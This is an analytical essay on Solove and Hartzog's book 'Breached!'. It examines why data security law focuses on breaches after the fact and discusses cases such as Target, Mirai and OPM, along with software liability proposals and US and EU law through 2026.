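# "Breached!" by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog: why data security law fails and how to fix it

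## How data security law works and why the book says it fails

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2022), in *Breached! Why Data Security Law Fails and How to Improve It*, argue that the law on protecting personal data fails because it concentrates on breaches and on the organizations that suffer them. Both are American law professors who specialize in privacy. Hartzog was at Boston University and Solove at George Washington University when Boston University published The Record's interview *People-Centric Policy for a Digital World*. The book has nine chapters, including an introduction and a conclusion. Part I (chapters 2 and 3) tells the recent history of large breaches and surveys the law. Part II (chapters 4 to 8) proposes what the book calls holistic data security, in which the law manages risk across everyone whose conduct makes breaches more likely or more harmful, and applies before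 a breach as well as after one.

A data breach is unauthorized access to, or exposure of, personal data, but legal definitions vary. California's statute applies when an unauthorized person has probably acquired the data, so it may not cover an intruder who reads a file without copying it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much broader. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that the regulation also covers accidental loss, alteration and destruction, and that a single letter sent to the wrong address can qualify.

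Data security is the protection of personal data. Cybersecurity is broader and covers every kind of information and system, from trade secrets to weapons controls. Solove and Hartzog treat data security as one part of privacy in chapter 7, which Hartzog (2026) submitted to Vermont's legislature as *Unifying Data Privacy and Security*. They quote the law professor Derek Bambauer's distinction that privacy determines who should have access to information, while security puts that decision into effect.

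### The Target breach

The book opens with the theft of customer data from Target, the American retail chain, in late 2013. *‘Kill Chain’ Analysis of Target Data Breach is a Chilling Read* (Kennedy, 2014) summarizes a reconstruction of the theft that US Senate staff made from public information, some of it unconfirmed.

The attackers started with a contractor, a Pennsylvania heating and air-conditioning firm with remote access to the part of Target's network that handled invoices and project management. They sent the firm phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or running malicious software, and appear to have stolen its passwords. Target did not require a second proof of identity from every vendor. From the billing system, the attackers reached the checkout terminals, probably by exploiting default account names in management software. There they installed a program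 called BlackPOS, which copied card data as customers swiped. They then moved the data through Target's network to servers abroad.

Target had software to detect this kind of attack. It issued alerts on November 30 and December 2, and Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014) quotes a news report that the alerts came before the hackers had begun transmitting data. Target's staff appear not to have acted on them. Target testified that its investigators went back to look only after the Justice Department called in mid-December. On December 19, Target announced the theft of data from up to 40 million cards, about a day after the blogger Brian Krebs broke the story, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal. The Senate staff put the total at 70 to 110 million customer records.

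The case supports the book's argument because Target looked healthy on a checklist. It had written policies, a large security team and expensive software, and shortly before the intrusion it was certified under the payment card industry's security standard. According to the book, the failures were human: somebody clicked a link, somebody turned off part of the software, and people ignored the warnings. But an alert that looks unmissable in hindsight may have been one of many at the time. Kennedy compares the Senate staff's list of missed opportunities to Monday-morning quarterbacking.

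### Three kinds of law

Chapter 3 sorts data security law into breach notification laws, safeguards laws and private lawsuits.

A breach notification law requires an organization to tell affected people or authorities that a breach has happened. California's 2003 statute was the first, and it became famous in 2005 because of a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that compiled dossiers on nearly every American adult. Fraudsters posing as a legitimate business signed up as a client and obtained data on about 162,000 people. ChoicePoint notified only the 35,000 or so victims in California, the only state that required it, until attorneys general from 19 other states demanded the same for their residents. By 2018 every state had such a law.

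State breach notification laws still differ a good deal. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 36 of the 51 jurisdictions require a report to the attorney general or another agency, and 24 let individuals sue over violations of the notification rules. Only 20 set a deadline in days for telling consumers. The others use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay", which leave a lot of room for slow notice. For example, California adopted a 30-day limit in 2025, and only about a tenth of the California notices from 2020 to 2025 with known dates would have met it.

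Safeguards laws require administrative, physical and technical measures to protect data, such as staff training, locked rooms and encryption. A standard example is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute. In October 2021 New Jersey announced a settlement with a fertility clinic over a breach that compromised the data of 14,663 patients. According to the law firm Hunton, the state alleged that the clinic had violated HIPAA's rules by removing safeguards for health information.

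Private lawsuits are the remaining kind of data security law. Chapter 3 begins with one against a Veterans Affairs hospital that lost a laptop holding unencrypted records of about 7,400 patients. The patients sued over their distress, the heightened risk of identity theft and the money they had spent protecting themselves. The court found the breach "disconcerting" but ruled against them because nobody had yet used the data for fraud.

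The GDPR contains all three. It requires organizations to keep personal data appropriately secure. They must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and they must tell the affected people directly when the risk is high. Victims can also sue for damages, although Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues observe that such suits are rare in Europe and that many judges there award little.

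### The argument in steps

The book's case against this body of law runs roughly as follows:

1. Notice tells people about a breach. It does not prevent the breach or cure the damage.
2. Regulators mostly enforce safeguards laws after a breach has happened.
3. The penalties they impose add little to costs that are already large.
4. Courts often find that the victims have suffered no harm the law recognizes.
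5. So the law reacts to breaches and does little to prevent them.

*Breached!* points out that people can do little when they receive a breach notification letter. They can change a password but not a fingerprint, and those who receive many such letters stop reading them. The free credit monitoring usually offered detects only some kinds of fraud. The book also argues that notification works like a fine on careful and careless organizations alike, because the cost of sending letters depends on the number of victims and not on how careless the organization was. This incentive argument is weaker than it looks. A careful company pays the same amount per breach, but if its care does any good, it has fewer breaches and a lower expected bill. Economists defend strict liability in other fields for this reason.

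Solove and Hartzog say that enforcement authorities wait for a breach before they act. They are describing a habit more than a limit on regulators' powers. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can treat a company's statements about security as promises and bring a case when the company breaks them, even if no breach has occurred. If they are right, part of the remedy needs no new law, only regulators with the staff and the will to inspect earlier.

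In passages from the book that Solove posted, he and Hartzog write that penalties "are often far smaller than the overall costs of the breach". If so, companies already have a strong financial reason to avoid breaches, and the book does not fully explain why they keep having them. Executives may underestimate the odds. Much of the damage may fall on customers and never reach the company's accounts, which is how Solove and Hartzog explain identity theft. Or companies may bear the costs in a way that doesn't reward good security, a possibility that David Stein, a critic of existing data security law, takes up below.

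The first obstacle for people who sue over a data breach is standing, the rule that a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to. Solove and Danielle Citron's earlier article, *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), traces how courts have applied this rule. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a case about government surveillance, the Supreme Court refused to count fear of future harm, or money spent guarding against it, unless the harm was "certainly impending". Many lower courts then applied the ruling to data breaches and dismissed the suits. But in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* the Seventh Circuit reasoned that hackers presumably steal card data to commit fraud sooner or later, and the Sixth and Ninth Circuits also accepted increased risk as an injury. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court said that a risk of harm could sometimes be concrete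 enough, but did not explain when. It has since moved toward the defendants' side, holding in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone cannot support a federal claim for damages.

The premise about courts describes their rulings fairly well, but it describes the pressure on companies less accurately. Chapter 3 itself cites a study of 230 breach lawsuits filed between 2004 and 2014, half of which ended in settlement, because even a weak case is expensive to fight.

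The settlement by Anthem, a large American health insurer, shows what such a case can yield. Anthem paid $115 million over a breach involving nearly 80 million records:

$115,000,000 ÷ 80,000,000 ≈ $1.44 per record

The Anthem settlement comes to about $1.47 per person, based on the figure of 78 million people affected in Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Emerging Issues in Data Breach and Privacy Regulation Class Actions*. That is an average over everyone affected, and Solove and Hartzog say that most victims in these settlements get nothing. The Anthem plaintiffs were also lucky to have Judge Koh. *An Assessment of the Anthem Data Breach Litigation Rulings* (Dissent, 2016) includes a commentary by David Silverman, who wrote that she had "again gone against the tide" with two rulings in the plaintiffs' favor. Target's customers settled for $10 million, or about 25 cents for each of the 40 million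 cards.

These sums show that lawsuits compensate people badly. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because Anthem had to pay the full $115 million, not just $1.44 per person. Whether that was enough to change its behavior depends on what adequate security would have cost, which we can't learn from the settlement figure.

### Do notification laws change anything?

According to Chapter 3, notification laws have helped by making breaches public and giving executives a reputational reason to spend on security. The research suggests that the effect is real but modest.

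The best evidence on company behavior comes from Raviv Murciano-Goroff, whose work Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe. He used archived data to determine when about 214,000 companies updated their web server software in the years before and after California's law. Firms headquartered in California installed updates one to four weeks earlier than firms elsewhere. Earlier updates matter because attackers often exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. But Bisogni points out in *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the applicable law depends on where the affected customers live, not on where the company is based. Many firms outside California had Californian customers, so the law covered them too. If they also responded to it, the study understates the effect.

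The standard study of how breach notification laws affect identity theft is by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011). They used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009, when states were adopting these laws at different times, and estimated that adoption reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1 percent on average.

The usual theory is that companies will invest in security because customers leave a firm that discloses a breach. A more recent paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* by Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), tests this on Home Depot, the home improvement chain, which in September 2014 acknowledged a breach that exposed 56 million payment cards. The researchers obtained debit card transactions at 302 stores over 20 weeks. Every store belonged to the breached company, so they had no unaffected group for comparison and instead compared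 stores by their distance from a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival. They reasoned that customers could easily switch if their Home Depot had a Lowe's within three miles, as 188 stores did, while customers of the other 114 had no convenient alternative. If disclosure drives shoppers away, sales at the 188 stores should have fallen relative to the rest.

The paper found no detectable effect on sales. Its estimate was zero, and it stayed near zero with cutoffs other than three miles. When the stores were split into four groups by earlier sales, the estimates varied more, from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that the laws may be ineffective.

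That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The sales estimate has a standard error of about 9 percent, so the data are compatible with a relative fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a drop of much more than 5 percent unlikely. More important, the study measures revenue, not security. A breach can also hurt a company without reducing its revenue. An earlier paper by Liang and Telang, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite, put the cost of Home Depot's response at $300 million. The result for one retailer also may not apply to other organizations. The same review cites research finding that, where patients had alternatives, American hospitals lost a significant number of them in the long run after a breach. Today's General Counsel's *Lessons Unlearned* reports that Target's store traffic, sales and share price all fell after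 its breach, though without any comparison group.

Hydari and colleagues do offer one fact that counts against disclosure. The malware at Home Depot was a variant of the BlackPOS program that had hit Target the year before. Target's breach was one of the most publicized, yet Home Depot did not protect its registers in time.

Together, these studies support a moderate form of the first premise. Notification seems to have sped up patching and slightly reduced identity theft, but it has plainly not prevented enough harm to justify how heavily legislatures rely on it.

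### What breach counts can prove

Chapter 3 also bases its argument on a broad trend. Since 2005 legislatures have passed more and more data security laws, while breaches have grown larger and more frequent. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that tallies data compromises in the United States each year, counted 3,158 in 2024, close to the record of about 3,200 set the year before. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse has collected more than 85,000 breach notifications since 2005, though a single breach can produce notifications in many states.

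Counts like these cannot show that the law failed, first of all because the law is what makes companies report breaches. Before 2003 a company could keep a breach quiet. Each new state statute, wider definition of personal data and new public register (21 states now have one) increases the number of reported breaches even if the true number stays the same. In the month after ChoicePoint's disclosure, four major companies announced breaches of their own, and the notification law is unlikely to have caused those breaches.

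The amount of data, the number of organizations holding it, and the profits from stealing it also grew enormously over these two decades. A fair test would compare the number of breaches with how many there would have been without the laws, or at least measure how the rate per company or per record has changed. The raw totals show only that two decades of lawmaking have not made breaches rare. The book's stronger claim, that breaches continue because the law focuses too much on them, depends on its account of incentives being right.

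### When better security raises the expected penalty

Stein (2023), in *Data Insecurity Law*, explains those incentives differently. He agrees that the law fails but rejects the usual explanation, that regulators enforce too little and the law overlooks some of the harm. He observes that most sanctions follow a company's discovery of a breach. The threat of punishment can work as intended on a company that buys its software, but he argues that a company that builds software and runs it as an online service should expect greater sanctions if it improves its security.

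A toy calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a service has a 10 percent chance of a breach in a given year and a 30 percent chance of noticing one if it occurs. Its chance of facing a sanction is 3 percent. It then invests in security, mainly in monitoring, which cuts the chance of a breach to 8 percent and raises the chance of noticing one to 80 percent. Users are safer, but the chance of a sanction has more than doubled, to 6.4 percent. The chance of a sanction rises whenever detection improves by a larger factor than breaches decline.

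The effect should be weaker when outsiders find the breach anyway. The Justice Department alerted Target to its breach, and a journalist exposed Home Depot's. Such thefts come to light because criminals use the stolen card numbers and banks notice. Stolen messages or medical files may leave no such trail, so a company that doesn't look for a breach may never have to disclose one. Stein adds that online services hold most personal data and that offline firms rely heavily on those services, so the problem is not rare.

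Much of this supports Solove and Hartzog. It offers one reason penalties after a breach disappoint even when breaches are expensive, and Stein, like them, wants lawmakers to look at the whole system rather than single incidents. But it also weakens the case for part of their program, because Stein criticizes proposals that extend or strengthen existing law while still relying on deterrence by punishment. Holding more parties responsible, including software makers, would have the same problem if penalties still depended on someone discovering a breach.

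A regulator could avoid this problem by judging a company's security practices whether or not a breach has come to light, or by being more lenient with companies that find and report their own breaches. The first option is close to Solove and Hartzog's call for law that applies earlier. But it requires inspectors who can tell good security from the appearance of it, and the people who certified Target just before its break-in could not.

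## Who else should answer for a breach besides the breached company

Earlier inspections would still concern only the company that holds the data. Solove and Hartzog's holistic data security would cover every actor that contributes to the risk, a group that chapter 4 calls the data ecosystem. The best time for the law to step in is sometimes long before a breach, while engineers are designing a product, and sometimes after a breach but before thieves have used the data. Organizations would still choose their own balance between security and convenience, within limits that protect everyone else.

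Each of these actors can now blame another, which Solove and Hartzog compare to a game of hot potato. Chapter 5 opens with the example of Snapchat, an app that promised to make messages disappear. In 2014 hackers posted pictures and videos taken by Snapchat users, which they had obtained through an outside program that let people save them. Snapchat answered that nobody had breached its servers and that its terms of use prohibited such programs, but the prohibition was in fine print that never mentioned security.

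### The public health comparison

Hartzog models a better system on public health. In The Record's interview, he notes that hand washing protects other people as well as the washer, and that health authorities prepare for outbreaks they know will come. In WhoWhatWhy's *Why We Should Not Take Data Breaches for Granted*, he credits the idea to other scholars and describes it as attention to the overall health of information systems instead of whether one person got hacked. The comparison supports spending on prevention across a whole population and on resilience, which limits the damage from breaches that still happen.

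The comparison with disease fits some attacks much better than others. Malicious software that scans the internet for weak devices spreads rather like a germ, and every device that resists it leaves fewer machines to attack the rest. But when an intruder has chosen a particular company, securing 95 of its 100 entrances may achieve little, because the intruder will look for the other five. Germs adapt to drugs by evolving resistance, whereas attackers can read security bulletins, and a published fix can show them exactly what to attack on machines whose owners haven't installed it.

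### Designers and the Mirai botnet

Chapter 5 sorts the neglected actors into six kinds. It focuses most on designers, who make insecure devices and software, and its main example is an attack on Brian Krebs, the journalist who first reported the Target breach.

In 2016 someone knocked Krebs's website offline with a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests from many computers until it can't respond. Krebs and his readers suspected revenge, because his reporting on vDOS, a business that sold such attacks, had led to its closure and the arrest of two founders. The site stayed down for days, until Google began protecting it under a free program for journalists.

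The requests came from security cameras, video recorders and printers that belonged to ordinary people. The attackers had infected the devices with malware called Mirai, which got in through their factory passwords, and then ordered all of them to contact Krebs's site at once. A few weeks later, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that ran a large part of the internet's address system, and cut off Twitter, Reddit, Spotify and dozens of other sites.

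According to Fortune (2016), the manufacturers had not required buyers to change the default password, and some began recalls. SC Magazine's *The times, they are a-changing* reports that Xiongmai, one of the companies that began a recall, admitted the passwords were weak but also seemed to blame its customers for keeping them.

Mirai is a good argument for regulating designers because the market had no way of fixing the problem. A hijacked camera still works, so its owner may never notice, and the owner couldn't have judged its security in the shop. Krebs, the journalist the cameras attacked, had no say in which ones strangers bought. Catching the culprits couldn't have solved the problem either. Three men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but its code was already public and anyone could reuse it.

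By the book's definitions, the attack on Krebs was a cybersecurity problem rather than a data breach, because it took his site offline without exposing anyone's personal data. It still bears on data security, because a factory password that lets a stranger use a camera in such an attack can also let him watch through it. This flaw proved easy to legislate against. Since 2020 California has required connected devices to have either a unique password or a step that makes the user set a new one, and Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024.

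### Distributors, amplifiers and miseducators

Distributors such as ad networks and app stores pass other people's threats on to the public. Ad networks place ads on thousands of websites, mostly automatically, and criminals slip in ads that install malware. In 2017, fake software updates appeared on the website of Equifax, the credit bureau. One study the book cites found major security flaws in 43 percent of Android apps and 38 percent of Apple ones, even though app stores appear well guarded. Both kinds of business could screen more carefully, but they have little reason to spend the money.

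Amplifiers are companies that collect so much personal data that a breach does far more damage. The book's chief examples are credit bureaus and data brokers such as ChoicePoint. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after its breach. Most people in its files never chose to deal with it and cannot take their business elsewhere. Chapter 5 also criticizes judges for treating size as an excuse. In *Sarver v. Experian*, a man lost a loan because the credit bureau had wrongly recorded him as bankrupt. The court ruled against him, reasoning that a company processing over 50 million updates a day could not investigate every anomaly. The case concerned accuracy, not security, but a company that hoards data carelessly could use the same reasoning to defend itself after a breach.

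Miseducators train people in habits that criminals exploit. After a breach, the note-taking service Evernote emailed 50 million users to warn them never to click on password-reset requests in emails. The same email contained a password-reset link, to an address that wasn't Evernote's. Banks teach a similar habit when they phone customers and ask them to prove who they are, without offering any proof in return.

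### Governments that weaken security

Facilitators create openings for attackers. The book's example is governments that demand back doors into encryption, which would let investigators read scrambled data. Hartzog objects in the WhoWhatWhy interview that nobody can build an entrance that admits only the good guys. Anyone who steals or discovers the key can use it too, and the added mechanism may introduce flaws of its own. The danger became concrete in 2024, when hackers linked to China broke into American phone carriers and reportedly reached the systems the carriers keep for court-ordered wiretaps.

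The police do lose something when they cannot read evidence. In *The Key to Lawful Access*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Mack (2020) examined the alternatives proposed in the encryption debate and found them inadequate. One common suggestion is for investigators to hack suspects' devices individually, which requires knowing about flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed.

*Breached!* criticizes exploiters, who find flaws and use them instead of reporting them. The National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, built a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The tool leaked, and in 2017 criminals used it in WannaCry, a worldwide ransomware attack that locked victims' files and demanded payment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for stockpiling such flaws. Solove and Hartzog object to both back doors and hoarded flaws. Each objection is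 reasonable, but together they leave investigators with few ways into a locked phone, a drawback that should be weighed against the security benefits.

### What the book leaves open

Chapter 5 argues that all these actors should bear more responsibility but does not choose a way to impose it. Solove and Hartzog mention lawsuits, fines, prohibitions, nudges and cooperative regulation, and call their argument a first step. They don't set a standard of conduct for each kind of actor, and they ask only that software meet "a reasonable standard".

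This makes the proposal easy to accept but hard to test. A ban on factory passwords would satisfy it, and so would a rule making software companies pay for every flaw, though the two would have very different effects. The right way to hold an actor accountable also depends on who it is. A lawsuit might discipline a camera maker, but it would work poorly against a spy agency, and hardly anyone would sue a bank for teaching customers to trust phone calls.

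### Should software makers pay?

Other writers have worked out the details of software liability. American software makers rarely pay for breaches. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*, traces this mainly to the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over purely financial harm. Courts have allowed suits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection, but the costs of a data breach are usually purely financial. Software licenses also disclaim liability, and judges routinely enforce them.

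Solove and Hartzog compare software makers to a shampoo company, which would have to pay if its product dissolved customers' scalps. Software makers can also fix a flaw at its source, while users are bad at protecting themselves. The book quotes an industry rule of thumb that a quarter of users install a fix on the day it comes out, another quarter within a month, another quarter within a year, and the rest never.

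Every complex program contains flaws, and many go unnoticed for years, so a flaw alone is poor evidence of carelessness. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2024) says the problem comes down to how buggy is too buggy. He argues that courts should look first at the product, because guidelines for developing software don't establish when the result is bad enough to justify liability. His proposal, modeled on building codes, would make software companies automatically liable for a short list of notorious defects, drawn from a catalog of common weaknesses that the nonprofit MITRE maintains under a government contract. For subtler defects, a company that had followed secure development practices could claim a safe harbor, a legal protection from liability. In either case, the company would pay only if an attacker had exploited the flaw and harmed someone.

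Some security specialists answer that even a well-known defect may be acceptable where an attack is unlikely. That is fair for a program on an isolated machine, but it does little to excuse the makers of internet-connected cameras with factory passwords.

Software makers are also hard to hold liable because a criminal comes between them and the harm. Musser recounts that courts have refused to hold manufacturers liable when a mass shooter used their bullets, terrorists made a bomb from their fertilizer or a poisoner tampered with their Tylenol. Courts have been more willing to hold landlords liable. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord who stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults in the building was held liable for the next one. Software developers resemble landlords in that often only they can take the precaution, but the landlord in *Kline*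 knew about particular crimes. By that reasoning, the duty would be strongest for flaws that attackers are already known to use, such as factory passwords after Mirai.

Causation may be harder to deal with. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, so the spy agency, Microsoft and the organizations that hadn't updated could all blame one another. Fixes can also do damage, as when Intel had to correct a flaw in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to half. If a customer refuses such a patch and is then hacked, a court could assign each party a percentage of the blame, but only roughly. A victim of identity theft may not know which of several breaches exposed the data the thief used.

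It may be unfair to hold programmers liable for flaws in open-source software, which they publish for anyone to reuse. In 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component present on as many as 93 percent of cloud servers. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Suing people who give their code away would mostly lead them to stop, and Musser cites a survey of 123 articles on software liability, none of which endorsed it for open-source developers. An exemption for these developers need not cover companies that build free code into products they sell.

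There remains the fear of opportunistic suits after every incident, since defendants often settle even weak ones. A safe harbor helps only if a company can show early and cheaply that it qualifies, since otherwise the parties will spend years arguing about that instead. Caps on damages can also fail. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that Congress had created, proposed making vendors liable for known flaws they had not patched within 90 days, with a cap of 15 percent of annual revenue. Musser observes that the cap seems to apply to each suit separately. SolarWinds, a software company that hackers compromised that year, had 425 of the Fortune 500 as clients:

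425 × 15% = 6,375% of annual revenue

A cap on the total for each flaw would avoid this result, though it would also leave some victims with very little.

### Malpractice instead of product liability

Musser objects that most proposals cover only flaws that attackers exploit. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in Ukrainian accounting software. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Each incident cost about $10 billion. The Ukrainian firm could probably have done nothing to stop its attackers, while CrowdStrike appears to have skipped testing. Yet the usual proposals would expose only the Ukrainian firm to liability. They would also reward companies for rushing out security patches that break their customers' machines.

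He would treat software development as a profession, with duties like those of an accountant or lawyer. Developers would be liable for any careless mistake, but only to users with whom they have a contract or something close to one. This limits the possible damages and leaves out open-source programmers, who usually have no contract with anyone.

The argument is somewhat weaker for personal data, though. Musser concedes in a footnote that leaks, unlike crashes, come mainly from flaws that somebody exploits, so a rule limited to those flaws is less arbitrary here. His alternative would also give little to the people Solove and Hartzog worry about. Krebs had no contract with the makers of the cameras, and patients have none with the company that wrote their hospital's software. The hospital could sue the vendor, and that might be enough to make the vendor careful, but the patients would still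 have to seek compensation from the hospital.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has moved away from vendor liability. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for legislation to make software makers liable, with a safe harbor for careful ones and no liability for open-source developers. Congress did not pass it, but the administration used the government's buying power to require suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices. In June 2025 President Trump revoked much of an order Biden had issued late in his term to extend these requirements, and the White House criticized its "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". In January 2026 Trump's budget office also dropped the general requirement for attestations. The Federal Trade Commission can still pursue companies over poor security, but its cases are sporadic.

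By contrast, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most connected devices and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. The act set September 11, 2026 as the date when they must start reporting actively exploited flaws within 24 hours, and December 11, 2027 as the start date for most other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Importers and retailers have to check that products carry the required marking, so the act covers some of the companies the book calls distributors, but not ad networks.

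Regulators can enforce these rules before anything goes wrong, so penalties need not depend on somebody discovering a breach. Stein identified that dependence as a weakness. However, manufacturers assess their own compliance for most products, and Target's certificate shows how little such paperwork can mean. The act also leaves out many stand-alone online services, which hold a great deal of personal data.

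Compensation comes under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, and manufacturers cannot exclude liability by contract. Judges may presume causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

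The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people keep for non-professional use. A leak of personal data does not count as damage in itself, and the preamble leaves leaks to the GDPR. A software maker may have to pay to restore a family's photographs if a defect lets an attacker erase them. If the attacker instead copies and publishes the photographs, the family will usually have to rely on the GDPR, which puts its duties on the organizations that handle personal data and not on the companies that write their software.

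## Collecting less data, limiting harm and designing for human error

Holding software companies and others that contribute to breaches accountable would prevent only some breaches. Hartzog says in the WhoWhatWhy interview that a hacker with enough resources can get into a company that has done everything right. Chapters 6 to 8 of *Breached!* cover measures that would help even then. The law could make stolen data less useful to thieves, make organizations hold less data, and require security that still works when people make ordinary mistakes.

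### Social Security numbers and easy credit

In the passages that Solove posted, he and Hartzog call the Social Security number "the worst password ever created". The US government introduced it in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Banks, hospitals and employers now use it to tell people with the same name apart, which causes little trouble by itself. But some institutions also accept it as proof of identity, so anyone who knows John Smith's number can pass for him. A number used this way has to be secret, yet Americans give theirs to many organizations over a lifetime, and it is very hard to change.

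They add that a leak of these numbers would do no harm if nobody used them as passwords. This goes a little too far, because a criminal could still use the numbers to match records on the same person from several breaches, though he could no longer use them to impersonate anyone.

The fraud also depends on lenders who approve applications on very little evidence. Hartzog mentions a man who got a credit card for his dog. He and Solove argue that lenders choose to be careless because proper vetting would cost them more than fraud does. Victims bear much of the burden of identity theft and may spend months clearing their names.

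After a breach, companies usually offer victims credit monitoring, which alerts them to odd entries in their credit reports. By then a thief may already have opened an account, and monitoring misses fraud that never reaches a credit report, such as a false claim for a tax refund. A credit freeze does more because it stops most new lenders from seeing a person's file, and few will lend without seeing it. Federal law has made freezes free since 2018, but people must request one from each of the three main credit bureaus. Freezing files by default would also protect people who never open the breach notice.

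Such a change would first burden lenders and credit bureaus, through stricter checks and fewer on-the-spot loans. Part of that burden would then pass to borrowers as slower approvals and perhaps higher prices. The checks would be hardest on people without a passport, a smartphone or a fixed address.

Payment cards offer some evidence that moving the cost works. Federal law caps a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card at $50, so banks and shops bear most of the fraud and have good reason to prevent it. In October 2015 the main card networks began charging counterfeit fraud to whichever side, bank or shop, had not adopted chip cards. Visa reported that by the end of 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three quarters at shops that had switched. Thieves could do less with the kind of data they had taken from Target. Some moved to online purchases, where the chip doesn't help, so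 the overall gain was smaller than Visa's figure suggests.

### The front door and the back door

Stolen data also does less damage when there is less of it, so chapter 7 turns to privacy. Solove and Hartzog compare a hacker to a burglar who comes in through the back door. The front door is for anyone or anything an organization lets in, such as customers, employees and outside apps. Privacy rules govern that access, but security departments mostly guard the back door. The fraudsters at ChoicePoint came in through the front door as paying customers.

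The chapter describes four ways weak privacy leads to weak security. Lax control over who receives data lets people misuse it without breaking in. Unneeded data makes every breach worse. Permissive regulation leaves spyware and tracking tools in use, and these can expose sensitive information without a hack. For example, the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' exercise that revealed the locations of military bases. Finally, when nobody is responsible for a set of data, it tends to be forgotten on an unprotected server.

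Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, shows how keeping unneeded data can harm people. It charged users $19 to delete their information but then kept it for up to a year. In 2015 hackers posted its records online. Marriages broke up, people lost their jobs, and some killed themselves. The book puts the number of records posted at 3.2 million, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the breach exposed 36 million users' profiles. Deletion would have protected the users who had paid for it, though not the site's active members.

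In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel files, found that hackers had accessed about 21.5 million background-check records, with details of applicants' debts, drug use and psychological history. The files also covered 1.8 million of the applicants' relatives. The hackers took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which could expose an undercover agent traveling under another name. OPM had known of an intrusion since March 2014, and its inspector general had criticized its security since 2007.

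OPM had no full inventory of its servers and databases. Data mapping would have produced one and named a person responsible for each collection. That person might have asked why the agency kept decades of old files on its network. Minimization would have left the hackers with less to take, but the government needs its files on people who currently hold security clearances, and a foreign spy agency probably wants those most. Moving the older files to storage off the network would have protected them almost as well as deleting them.

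Requiring a second proof of identity at login, an ordinary security measure, might have mattered more than mapping. A 2014 audit faulted OPM for not requiring one, and Solove and Hartzog say that doing so would probably have prevented the breach. There is still a good case for mapping first, because an agency can't secure a system it doesn't remember it has.

### Was Cambridge Analytica a data breach?

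In March 2018 the Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested 50 million Facebook profiles through an outside app. The newspaper called this a major data breach, which Facebook denied. Its executives said that people had chosen to share their data with the app, and that nobody had stolen a password or broken into a system. If the developer then broke his agreement with Facebook, they argued, that was a different kind of violation. Alex Stamos, the company's security chief, added that people could condemn the conduct and still describe it accurately.

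Stamos had a point, because engineers need a word for break-ins and no software patch would have fixed access that Facebook allowed on purpose. But the claim that everyone had consented was wrong, because the app also collected data about its users' friends, who had never signed up for it. Facebook itself presented the request for permission, which made the app look official. It did not review such apps' privacy policies and checked only that the links to them worked. The FTC later fined Facebook $5 billion.

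Whether this was unauthorized access depends on whose authorization counts. Facebook had given the app access, so by its standard nothing went wrong when the app collected the friends' data. If the friends' authorization was needed, that collection was already a breach. The later transfer to Cambridge Analytica broke Facebook's rules, so nobody had authorized it, but it happened outside Facebook's systems.

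An incident that counts as a breach can trigger a duty to notify people, and Solove (2023) points out that California's privacy act lets individuals sue over data breaches but not over other privacy violations. He also describes how the FTC began to treat some privacy violations as breaches. It brought cases against GoodRx, a discount prescription service, and the fertility app Premom for sharing health data with outside companies contrary to their privacy notices, which it treated as a breach they should have reported. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. In 2024 the agency added unauthorized disclosures to the definition of a breach in its *Health Breach Notification Rule*.

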